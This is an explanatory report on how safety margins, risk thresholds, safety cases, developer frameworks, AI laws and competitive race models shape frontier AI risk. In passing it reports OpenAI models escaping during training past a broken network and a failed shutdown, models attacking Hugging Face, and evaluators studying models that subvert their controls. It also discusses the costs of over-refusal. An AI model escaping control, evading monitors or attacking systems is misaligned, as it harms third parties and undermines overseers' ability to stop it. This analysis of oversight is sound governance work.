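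Regulators can combine fixed limits with the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators have to apply ALARP to risks in between. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports criticisms that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

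### The value of a statistical life

The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million in analyses with a 2025 base year. Economists call this the value of a statistical life because it measures what people would give up to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people already consider such risks when they choose jobs and products.

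If a measure costs $50 million and would prevent three deaths, its benefits are worth $42.6 million, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP with a factor of 2, the same measure would be compulsory, because it costs less than $85.2 million, twice its benefits.

In its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), the Department of Transportation told analysts to use a standard value of $9.1 million, then repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. The same proportions today would give a range of about $8.1 million to $20.1 million, and the $50 million measure would pass only with values near the top of that range.

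This tests the value of a life but not the number of deaths, which is usually harder to estimate for a new technology. An analyst who can't estimate the probability of a disaster can instead calculate how much a safeguard would have to reduce it to justify the cost. To break even, a safeguard that costs $100 million a year would have to lower the annual probability of a disaster that would kill 1,000 people by 0.7 percentage points. People who can't agree on an estimate of the reduction may still agree on whether it is larger than that.

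### The best margin depends on who pays for failure

A small example shows how the methods differ. Each σ of safety margin costs 1, a violation costs 1,000, and errors are Gaussian, so a margin of m standard deviations fails with probability 1 − Φ(m). The expected total cost is

C(m) = m + 1,000 × (1 − Φ(m)).

A wider margin is worth having as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. The harm prevented by a small increase is 1,000 times the height of the bell curve at m, so the best margin satisfies

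1,000 × e^(−m²/2) / √(2π) = 1.

The solution is m = 3.46, with a failure probability of 0.027%.

If a company bears only a tenth of the harm, the 1,000 in the equation becomes 100. The company then chooses a margin of 2.72σ, which makes failure about twelve times as likely.

| Rule | Margin | Failure probability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that bears a tenth of the harm | 2.72σ | 0.33% | 6.03 |
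| Cost-benefit analysis | 3.46σ | 0.027% | 3.73 |
| ALARP with a factor of 3 | 3.77σ | 0.008% | 3.85 |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | 4.07σ | 0.002% | 4.10 |
| Fixed target of one in a billion | 6.00σ | 0.0000001% | 6.00 |

Choosing the narrower margin lowers the company's own expected cost by 0.44 and raises everyone else's by 2.74. Since 2.72σ is the best margin for the company, a better estimate of the risk would not persuade it to choose a wider one. The margin would widen only if the company had to bear more of the harm, or if someone else made the decision.

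The fixed target is about as wasteful as the company's choice, but in the opposite direction. Every fixed target implies a price for failure, even if nobody has stated it. This one would be the best margin only if a violation cost about 160 million, which may be reasonable for an airliner full of people but not for an office that is sometimes too warm.

Someone unsure of the best margin should usually choose a wider one. In this example, a margin 0.6σ too wide adds about 0.4 to the expected cost, while one 0.6σ too narrow adds about 1.3. The case for a wider margin is much stronger when the error distribution is unknown. If we replace the Gaussian formula with Cantelli's inequality, the margin with the lowest worst-case expected cost is about 12.5σ.

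### Risk thresholds for AI

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define such thresholds, which trigger stronger security and controls on release. One of these thresholds is the "Critical" level of cybersecurity skill that OpenAI thought Astra might have reached.

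Koessler and colleagues compare this approach with risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm can be. For example, one might forbid releasing a model that raises the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Capabilities are easier to test, but they are only an approximate guide to risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society can defend itself. A developer that considers only whether a capability could cause a disaster, and not how likely that is, may set its threshold too strictly.

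Risk thresholds also help a company compare different dangers. Without them, it might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. Setting the thresholds in advance makes it harder for the company to decide, once it has a finished model to sell, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. For example, a government might accept an additional 0.1% chance per year of a major biological attack. If 20 groups a year attempt one, and a model with a certain capability would raise each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the added risk is about 2% per year. A developer could release a model with that capability only with safeguards that stop 95% of the added risk. If there are really 200 such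 groups, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5%.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't fully understand why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the people who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model can exploit this uncertainty to produce a low estimate.

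Koessler and colleagues accept that unreliable estimates are currently the main limitation of risk thresholds, so they want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company could be required to notify its board or a regulator when an estimate exceeds the limit. To make estimates harder to manipulate, a company could ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate. Koessler and colleagues also point out that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes that level down.

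The last point is a good reason to attempt an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. If experts' figures range from a hundredth of the limit to a hundred times it, the limit can't settle the decision. It is more useful when even the optimistic estimates exceed it, or even the pessimistic ones fall below it.

Copying a limit from another industry doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because existing limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people and one in 10 million for one that kills 100, so the limit is a hundred times lower for ten times as many deaths.

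A risk threshold for AI also needs a baseline. For existing dangers such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to count only the risk that a model adds, and to measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. It is less clear whether the baseline should include models that competitors are about to release. If it does, every company could treat its own model as adding little risk because the others will be reckless.

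### Acceptance criteria in the EU code

The European Union has turned part of this approach into a procedure. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers of such models who sign it to specify criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether their model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to continue developing, selling or using it.

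The criteria divide each risk into tiers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and defined in advance, so that a developer can't relax them just before a release. All systemic risks must be at acceptable levels before the release.

Developers must also include a safety margin for gaps in their tests and for the possibility that someone will get around their safeguards. This is constraint tightening applied to test scores. If a dangerous tier begins at a score of 80, and earlier tests have underestimated models by up to 10 points, the developer should act as though the tier began at 70. This 10-point margin is harder to choose than the cart's 5 cm margin because the next model may have abilities that the old tests were not designed to find.

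CSET notes that developers still choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. Two companies can therefore follow the same procedure and accept very different risks, and a company that bears only a tenth of the harm still has a reason to choose a less cautious level. Setting the criteria in advance prevents last-minute changes but doesn't remove this incentive. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices align with the code and with California's AI safety law, but the company still manages the most serious risks under its own Preparedness Framework.

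### Safety cases

A developer that can't defend a single probability can still argue that its system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

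A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Before the September escape, OpenAI might have claimed that a model in training could do no damage on the internet because the network had no way out, a monitor would catch any attempt, and an automatic shutdown would stop the run in time. The monitor worked, but the network had a gap and the shutdown failed. A reviewer who read the argument beforehand could have asked for a test of the shutdown. A single figure for the whole system would not have prompted that request.

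The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, which is an obvious weakness. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report on OpenAI's September guidelines, describes a partial remedy. A second employee writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately. The dissenter still works for the company, so the report protects better against honest mistakes than against pressure to release.

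OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. An aircraft manufacturer can support its safety case with the known failure rates of many parts, but an AI developer often has only test results, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

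A safety case also can't determine what counts as "acceptably safe". Someone has to choose a standard, which could be a risk threshold, a comparison with existing models or a version of ALARP. The safety case then provides evidence that a system meets that standard. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to check the reasoning behind companies' risk estimates.

### The cost of too much caution

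A stricter rule can make a system less safe. The FAA normally limits how long a hidden fault may go unnoticed, but meeting the limit would sometimes require mechanics to do complicated work beside the runway, where they are more likely to make a mistake. In those cases, the FAA accepts a longer limit so that a properly equipped facility can do the work.

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If a medical model would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, holding it back for three months would lead to about 250 deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people by more than 0.25 percentage points. A reduction that large is implausible for a model that can do little damage, so delaying it would do more harm than good, but it is much more plausible for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

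Strict safeguards may also send users to a less safe system. Suppose a company's model causes serious harm in two conversations per million, and a rival's does so in ten. New safeguards would reduce the company's rate to one but annoy some users enough to switch. If more than about 11% of the company's users move to the rival, total harm goes up. The threshold is lower if those who leave mostly wanted to do something dangerous, and higher if they are mostly chemists and security researchers tired of having harmless questions refused.

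Nobody seems to have measured this effect well. Leike's comparison of DALL·E 2 with less restricted image generators is suggestive but shows only a correlation. A company that cites the risk of losing users to justify weakening a safeguard should at least show how many users have left, where they went, and whether the alternative is more dangerous.

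## Who sets the margin and who bears its cost

AI companies usually decide how strong their own safeguards should be, and they may weaken them for fear of losing users. Regulators set the limits that aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators must meet, but the leading AI developers write their own limits, judge whether their models are within them, and can rewrite them later. Governments have begun to regulate this process, but they mostly let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

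### How the developers decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out who decides whether a model is safe enough. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Staff experts draft a Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards |
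| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject the recommendation |
| Who oversees | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Evidence required | Tests of the models, an assessment of the safeguards, and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risks | Tests of the models, and evidence that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
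| Highest acceptable probability of a disaster | None stated | None stated |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors. The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. A decision needs their approval only when the argument for it relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

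Anthropic's employees can also object, but they can't block a release. At least 200 of them see the complete Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The company promises not to use contracts that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. At OpenAI, someone who writes a dissent report can't block a release either, and the training team only has to answer their objections.

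Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a governance body within the company similarly decides whether the safety case is adequate for release when a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels.

OpenAI uses numbers to define how severe a harm must be for its frameworks to cover it. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Neither document limits how likely such a harm may be, whereas the FAA sets limits of that kind for aircraft failures.

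Anthropic mostly describes likelihood in words. Two of the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) are that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two readers could agree with "very unlikely" even if one takes it to mean a 5% chance and the other a 0.01% chance.

Anthropic's policy used to call for a sixfold safety margin in scale between the model being tested and the point at which it might become dangerous. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin. This is a good reason to drop the figure, but without a number outsiders have no simple way to check whether the company is keeping a margin.

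OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold when its tests can't rule that out, which creates a margin without setting a number for it. This margin has the advantage of widening when OpenAI knows less, but it depends on OpenAI's judgment of what its tests can rule out.

One company can make many of these decisions, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI defined "Critical" cybersecurity skill and concluded on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the definition. The framework it wrote in April 2025 required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. If it specified them only after Astra came close to the threshold, it was setting the standard while a valuable model waited for release.

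Who can change a policy can matter more than who applies it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic at first committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this unconditional commitment with a plan for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

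Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. One revision strengthened oversight by letting the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Another narrowed oversight by requiring Anthropic to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to everyone with regular clearance. The board approves such changes after consulting the trust.

### What the law requires

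GovAI points out that company frameworks like these served as a foundation for the first AI safety laws. This helps explain why the laws regulate procedure more than the level of risk. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes the state laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

| Rule | What it requires of large developers | What they still choose |
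|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and justify accepting what remains | The criteria for acceptable risk, though the European Commission can intervene |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents within 15 days | The thresholds and safeguards in the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | The same |
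| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | The same |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Work with outside auditors or evaluators (a voluntary pledge) | The evaluators and much of their access |

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. But the developer can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. OpenAI says it will publish both within 30 days of a material change. A company may therefore face more legal risk for breaking a strict rule than for following a lax one.

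The fines may also be too small to change a decision. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The smallest company covered takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. If obeying the law delayed a product by two weeks and reduced revenue by a tenth over that time, the company would lose $1.9 million. Paying the fine would be cheaper, unless the company also expected damage to its reputation or larger penalties later.

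The EU's powers go further. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it finds serious evidence of systemic risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can therefore reject a level of risk that the developer has accepted.

Even so, none of the state laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, whereas an airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. If a developer's argument is weak, a regulator may find out only after the public has started using the model.

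### Evaluators inside the companies

Tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested inside OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work within the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo does such work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the attack supports it.

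In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the arrangement covers six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can remove non-public information from their reports.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a finding depended heavily on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence.

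METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold. Before the threshold was met, outside review was mostly optional unless the trust requested it.

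The evaluators at OpenAI have narrower access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, promised employee-level access in September. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the program does not meet Altman's commitment.

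In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, lists the terms of the pilot. Its staff get six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

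The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI's escapes in July and September both happened during development. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, it could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete report, but it could not tell the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, in which a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned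 that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, though.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misbehavior that the company's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

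Access alone does not make an evaluator independent. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Financial auditing rules would probably disqualify people with such ties.

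METR's public disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that it can criticize Anthropic, but it doesn't show that METR has any authority over the company. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a critical report, but Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR could only complain publicly.

### Who bears the cost

The company's shareholders pay first, through idle chips, delayed sales and extra computing. OpenAI has said it won't bill customers for monitoring. But a company can pass on some of its costs, and it can pass on more if its rivals have the same ones. Suppose a safeguard adds $1 to the monthly cost of serving a customer who pays $20. If the law requires every developer to use it, they can all charge about $21, and customers pay for the safeguard. If only one developer uses it, its customers can switch to a rival that still charges $20, so its shareholders absorb most of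 the dollar.

Customers also lose out by waiting for a better model, even when the price stays the same, and the delay doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

Refusals affect a much smaller group, such as biologists and security researchers whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Anthropic can exempt trusted users from its classifiers, and in 2024 it planned to vet partners for trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Exemptions recover capability without removing the safeguard for everyone else, but people who can't pass the vetting still bear the burden. If a classifier refuses 5% of biologists' legitimate requests and the company exempts the 60% who work for a recognized institution, the average refusal rate among biologists falls to 2%, but it stays at 5% for those without such an employer.

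Strict safeguards can also harm people other than the user. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI now gives people who defend computer systems a temporary advantage over attackers. If a model refuses to help a researcher find a flaw in widely used software, everyone who uses that software may stay exposed for longer. Anthropic's policy gives executives, directors, trustees, employees and outside reviewers a role in its decisions, but not users whose requests the safeguards block.

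The public carries the risk that remains after all the safeguards. For example, OpenAI ran its July cyber tests with reduced safeguards to see the models' full abilities. OpenAI chose the margin for those tests, and Hugging Face bore part of the harm when that margin proved too small.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would shift some of this cost to their shareholders and give developers a reason to choose wider margins. This works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. A company with $100 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage would pay for at most a tenth of it, so it would still have a reason to choose too narrow a margin.

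### Developers, an industry body or a regulator

The best argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they know the most about their models and can respond fastest. When Anthropic dropped its prescribed tests in 2024, it explained that such tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary. A legislature that had written the same tests into law would have taken longer to correct them.

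But knowing a model well doesn't entitle a company to decide how much risk other people should bear. The developers partly accept this. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. OpenAI has called for public institutions to evaluate models before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

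Developers that ask for regulation may still want to shape it in their favor. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked in October. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Developers have a legitimate interest in avoiding 50 different sets of rules, but a weak national rule would also be convenient for them.

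An industry body could act sooner than a legislature and draw on the expertise of several companies. Anthropic suggests that standards organizations and auditors could review safety arguments in the short run through voluntary agreements. But the body's members would share an interest in keeping the requirements easy to meet, and a developer that disliked them could leave. In Britain, HSE partly avoids this problem by agreeing on good practice for workplace safety with trade unions as well as employers, so people exposed to the danger have a say. An AI body could similarly include biologists, security researchers and representatives of the public.

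A regulator can bind every developer in its territory and doesn't lose sales when it delays a model. It may be too cautious, because people will blame it for a disaster it allowed but rarely for a useful product that arrived late. It also needs staff who understand the models, and evidence that only the companies have.

A British parliamentary committee recently asked Anthropic for that evidence, in the form of the complete METR report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that reasons against publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked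 for a copy by December 11.

Byrne is right about the distinction. Confidential disclosure carries some risk of a leak, but Anthropic already accepts that risk with METR's evaluators and at least 200 of its own employees. The company can defend keeping its research methods from competitors, but it is harder to defend letting the company being checked decide which public bodies may see the evidence.

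The decision can also be divided between government and developers. A government has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk the public should bear, because that is a political question. Developers can judge whether a model stays within that limit, which is mostly a technical question, if someone independent checks their work. Even before anyone agrees on a numerical limit, a regulator could choose the evaluators itself, pay them from a fee on all large developers, and read their complete reports in confidence. A developer could not then dismiss an evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

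## Why competition might shrink safety margins: models and other industries

A developer that sets its own safety margin also has to consider what its rivals will do. If narrower margins win customers, each developer may cut its own, even when they would all be better off if none did. Economists have modeled this problem for AI, and studies of car inspections, nuclear plants and airlines have measured what happened to safety under competition.

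### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both keep their safety margins, or both cut them, each expects to get 50. If only one cuts, it reaches the market sooner and gets 70, leaving 30 for the other. Each cut adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which each developer loses L.

Cutting its safety margin raises a developer's share by 20, from 50 to 70 if the other developer keeps its margin and from 30 to 50 if the other cuts too. It also raises the developer's expected loss by 0.05L. If L is below 400, a developer therefore does better by cutting, whatever the other does. The table shows what each developer can expect when L is 200.

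| | B keeps its margin | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its margin | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 60 |
| A cuts | A 60, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

Both developers cut their safety margins, and each ends up with 30 instead of 50. They split the prize as they would have with their margins intact, but now face a 10% chance of disaster. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If L is above 400, neither developer cuts, so competition doesn't always erode margins.

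A legal floor that binds both developers gives each of them 50 again, so a company can sincerely support a rule that it wouldn't follow alone. A rule that binds only A leaves A with 20 and B with 60. When L is 200, cutting gains a developer 10, so a regulator that catches half of all cuts needs a fine of more than 20 to deter them.

Liability works the same way. If a developer had to pay outsiders more than 200 for a disaster that its cut caused, the expected payment would exceed the gain of 10.

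A large lead can also protect the safety margin. Suppose A's lead makes the usual split 90/10, and a developer that cuts alone gains only 5. Cutting is then worthwhile only if L is below 100, so neither developer cuts when L is 200. This assumes that B can't catch up by cutting. If B could still gain 20 that way, it would cut.

Better safety technology can make the outcome worse. If L is 500, neither developer cuts. If a research breakthrough then halves the added risk of each cut to 2.5%, cutting brings a developer an expected loss of 12.5 and a gain of 20. Both cut, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 5%. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, a 2022 working paper by Trager and colleagues, models this kind of response. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of the model, warns that technical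 safety research alone may not be enough to make AI safe.

### More rivals, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability, a random number between 0 and μ, minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

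Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains δse/μ. It loses δ/n, which is the added risk of disaster multiplied by its chance of being the winner. The gain and the loss balance when

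s = μ/(en),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Extra teams and extra enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 2, so the range of capability is twice the most a team can gain by giving up all safety.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everyone's |
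|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is dangerous in this model because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

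These patterns have exceptions. Making capabilities public can lower the risk. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, when teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

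The model assumes a single winner and a single choice of safety, and that cutting safety always helps a team win. Its value for e is also debatable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that companies may prefer a rival's success to a disaster that would damage the whole economy, which would keep e below 1.

Later work disputes Armstrong's result about information. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that in a 2022 model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. The effect of publishing capabilities therefore depends on how much a developer can gain by cutting corners, so Armstrong's result alone is a poor argument for secrecy.

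### When developers have to buy safety

In their own model, Jensen and colleagues have each developer buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, and all of them lose if one does. The odds that a developer does not cause one are

s = A × X^α / p^θ,

where X is the computing it spends on safety, p is its performance, and A and α describe how productive safety work is. The exponent θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance grows with the computing spent on it, raised to the power β.

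Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the odds against a disaster are 9 to 1, a 90% chance of avoiding one. If computing becomes cheaper and the developer buys four times as much for both safety and performance, its performance doubles, and the extra safety work alone would double the odds. But at θ = 2, the doubled performance divides the odds by four, so overall they halve to 4.5 to 1 (82%). At θ = 0.5, they rise to 12.7 to 1 (93%). Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β, even though developers could move computing from performance to safety.

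A subsidy can reduce safety too. A small subsidy to one developer may intensify the race. A very large one makes disaster almost impossible, because the favored developer can win easily and still spend heavily on safety. When better performance makes safety much harder, subsidizing the more productive developer is more effective than helping its rival catch up. Helping a developer that is only slightly more worried about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe.

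Jensen and colleagues computed these results for particular values instead of proving them in general, and developers in the model can't enter or leave the race. Their finding that a large lead is safer also doesn't show whether one company should have so much power.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models developers that save money and move faster by ignoring safety procedures, but risk a setback that wipes out their own gains rather than harming everyone. Jensen and colleagues report that later work by Han and colleagues examined taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development. Both can reduce risk, but only the taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

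Markets can also reward safety directly. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast but unsafe, so a manufacturer has to make it both fast and safe. In the model, θ would then be low or even negative. This holds only if customers can judge safety and are the ones who would get hurt.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identify five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. The payoff example has a number for most of them:

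- Low advantage: a developer gains little by cutting alone. In the example, it gains 20 before counting the risk.
- Low exposure: a developer loses little by keeping its margin when the other cuts. Here its share falls by 20.
- Shared upside: both do well if both keep their margins. Here each gets 50.
- Shared downside: both do badly if both cut. Here each loses 0.1L.
- High trust: each expects the other to keep its margin.

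Trust between the developers matters when they face this choice repeatedly. It makes no difference when they choose only once and L is below 400, because each developer then does better by cutting safety regardless of what the competition does.

### Whether rivals can see a cut

Suppose the two developers face the same choice every year, L is 200, and each keeps its margin until it sees the other cut. A developer that secretly cuts its margin gains 10 a year while the other doesn't notice. Once the other responds by cutting, each gets 20 a year less than if both had kept their margins. If the developers value all years equally, a secret cut leaves a developer better off only if it stays hidden more than two thirds of the time.

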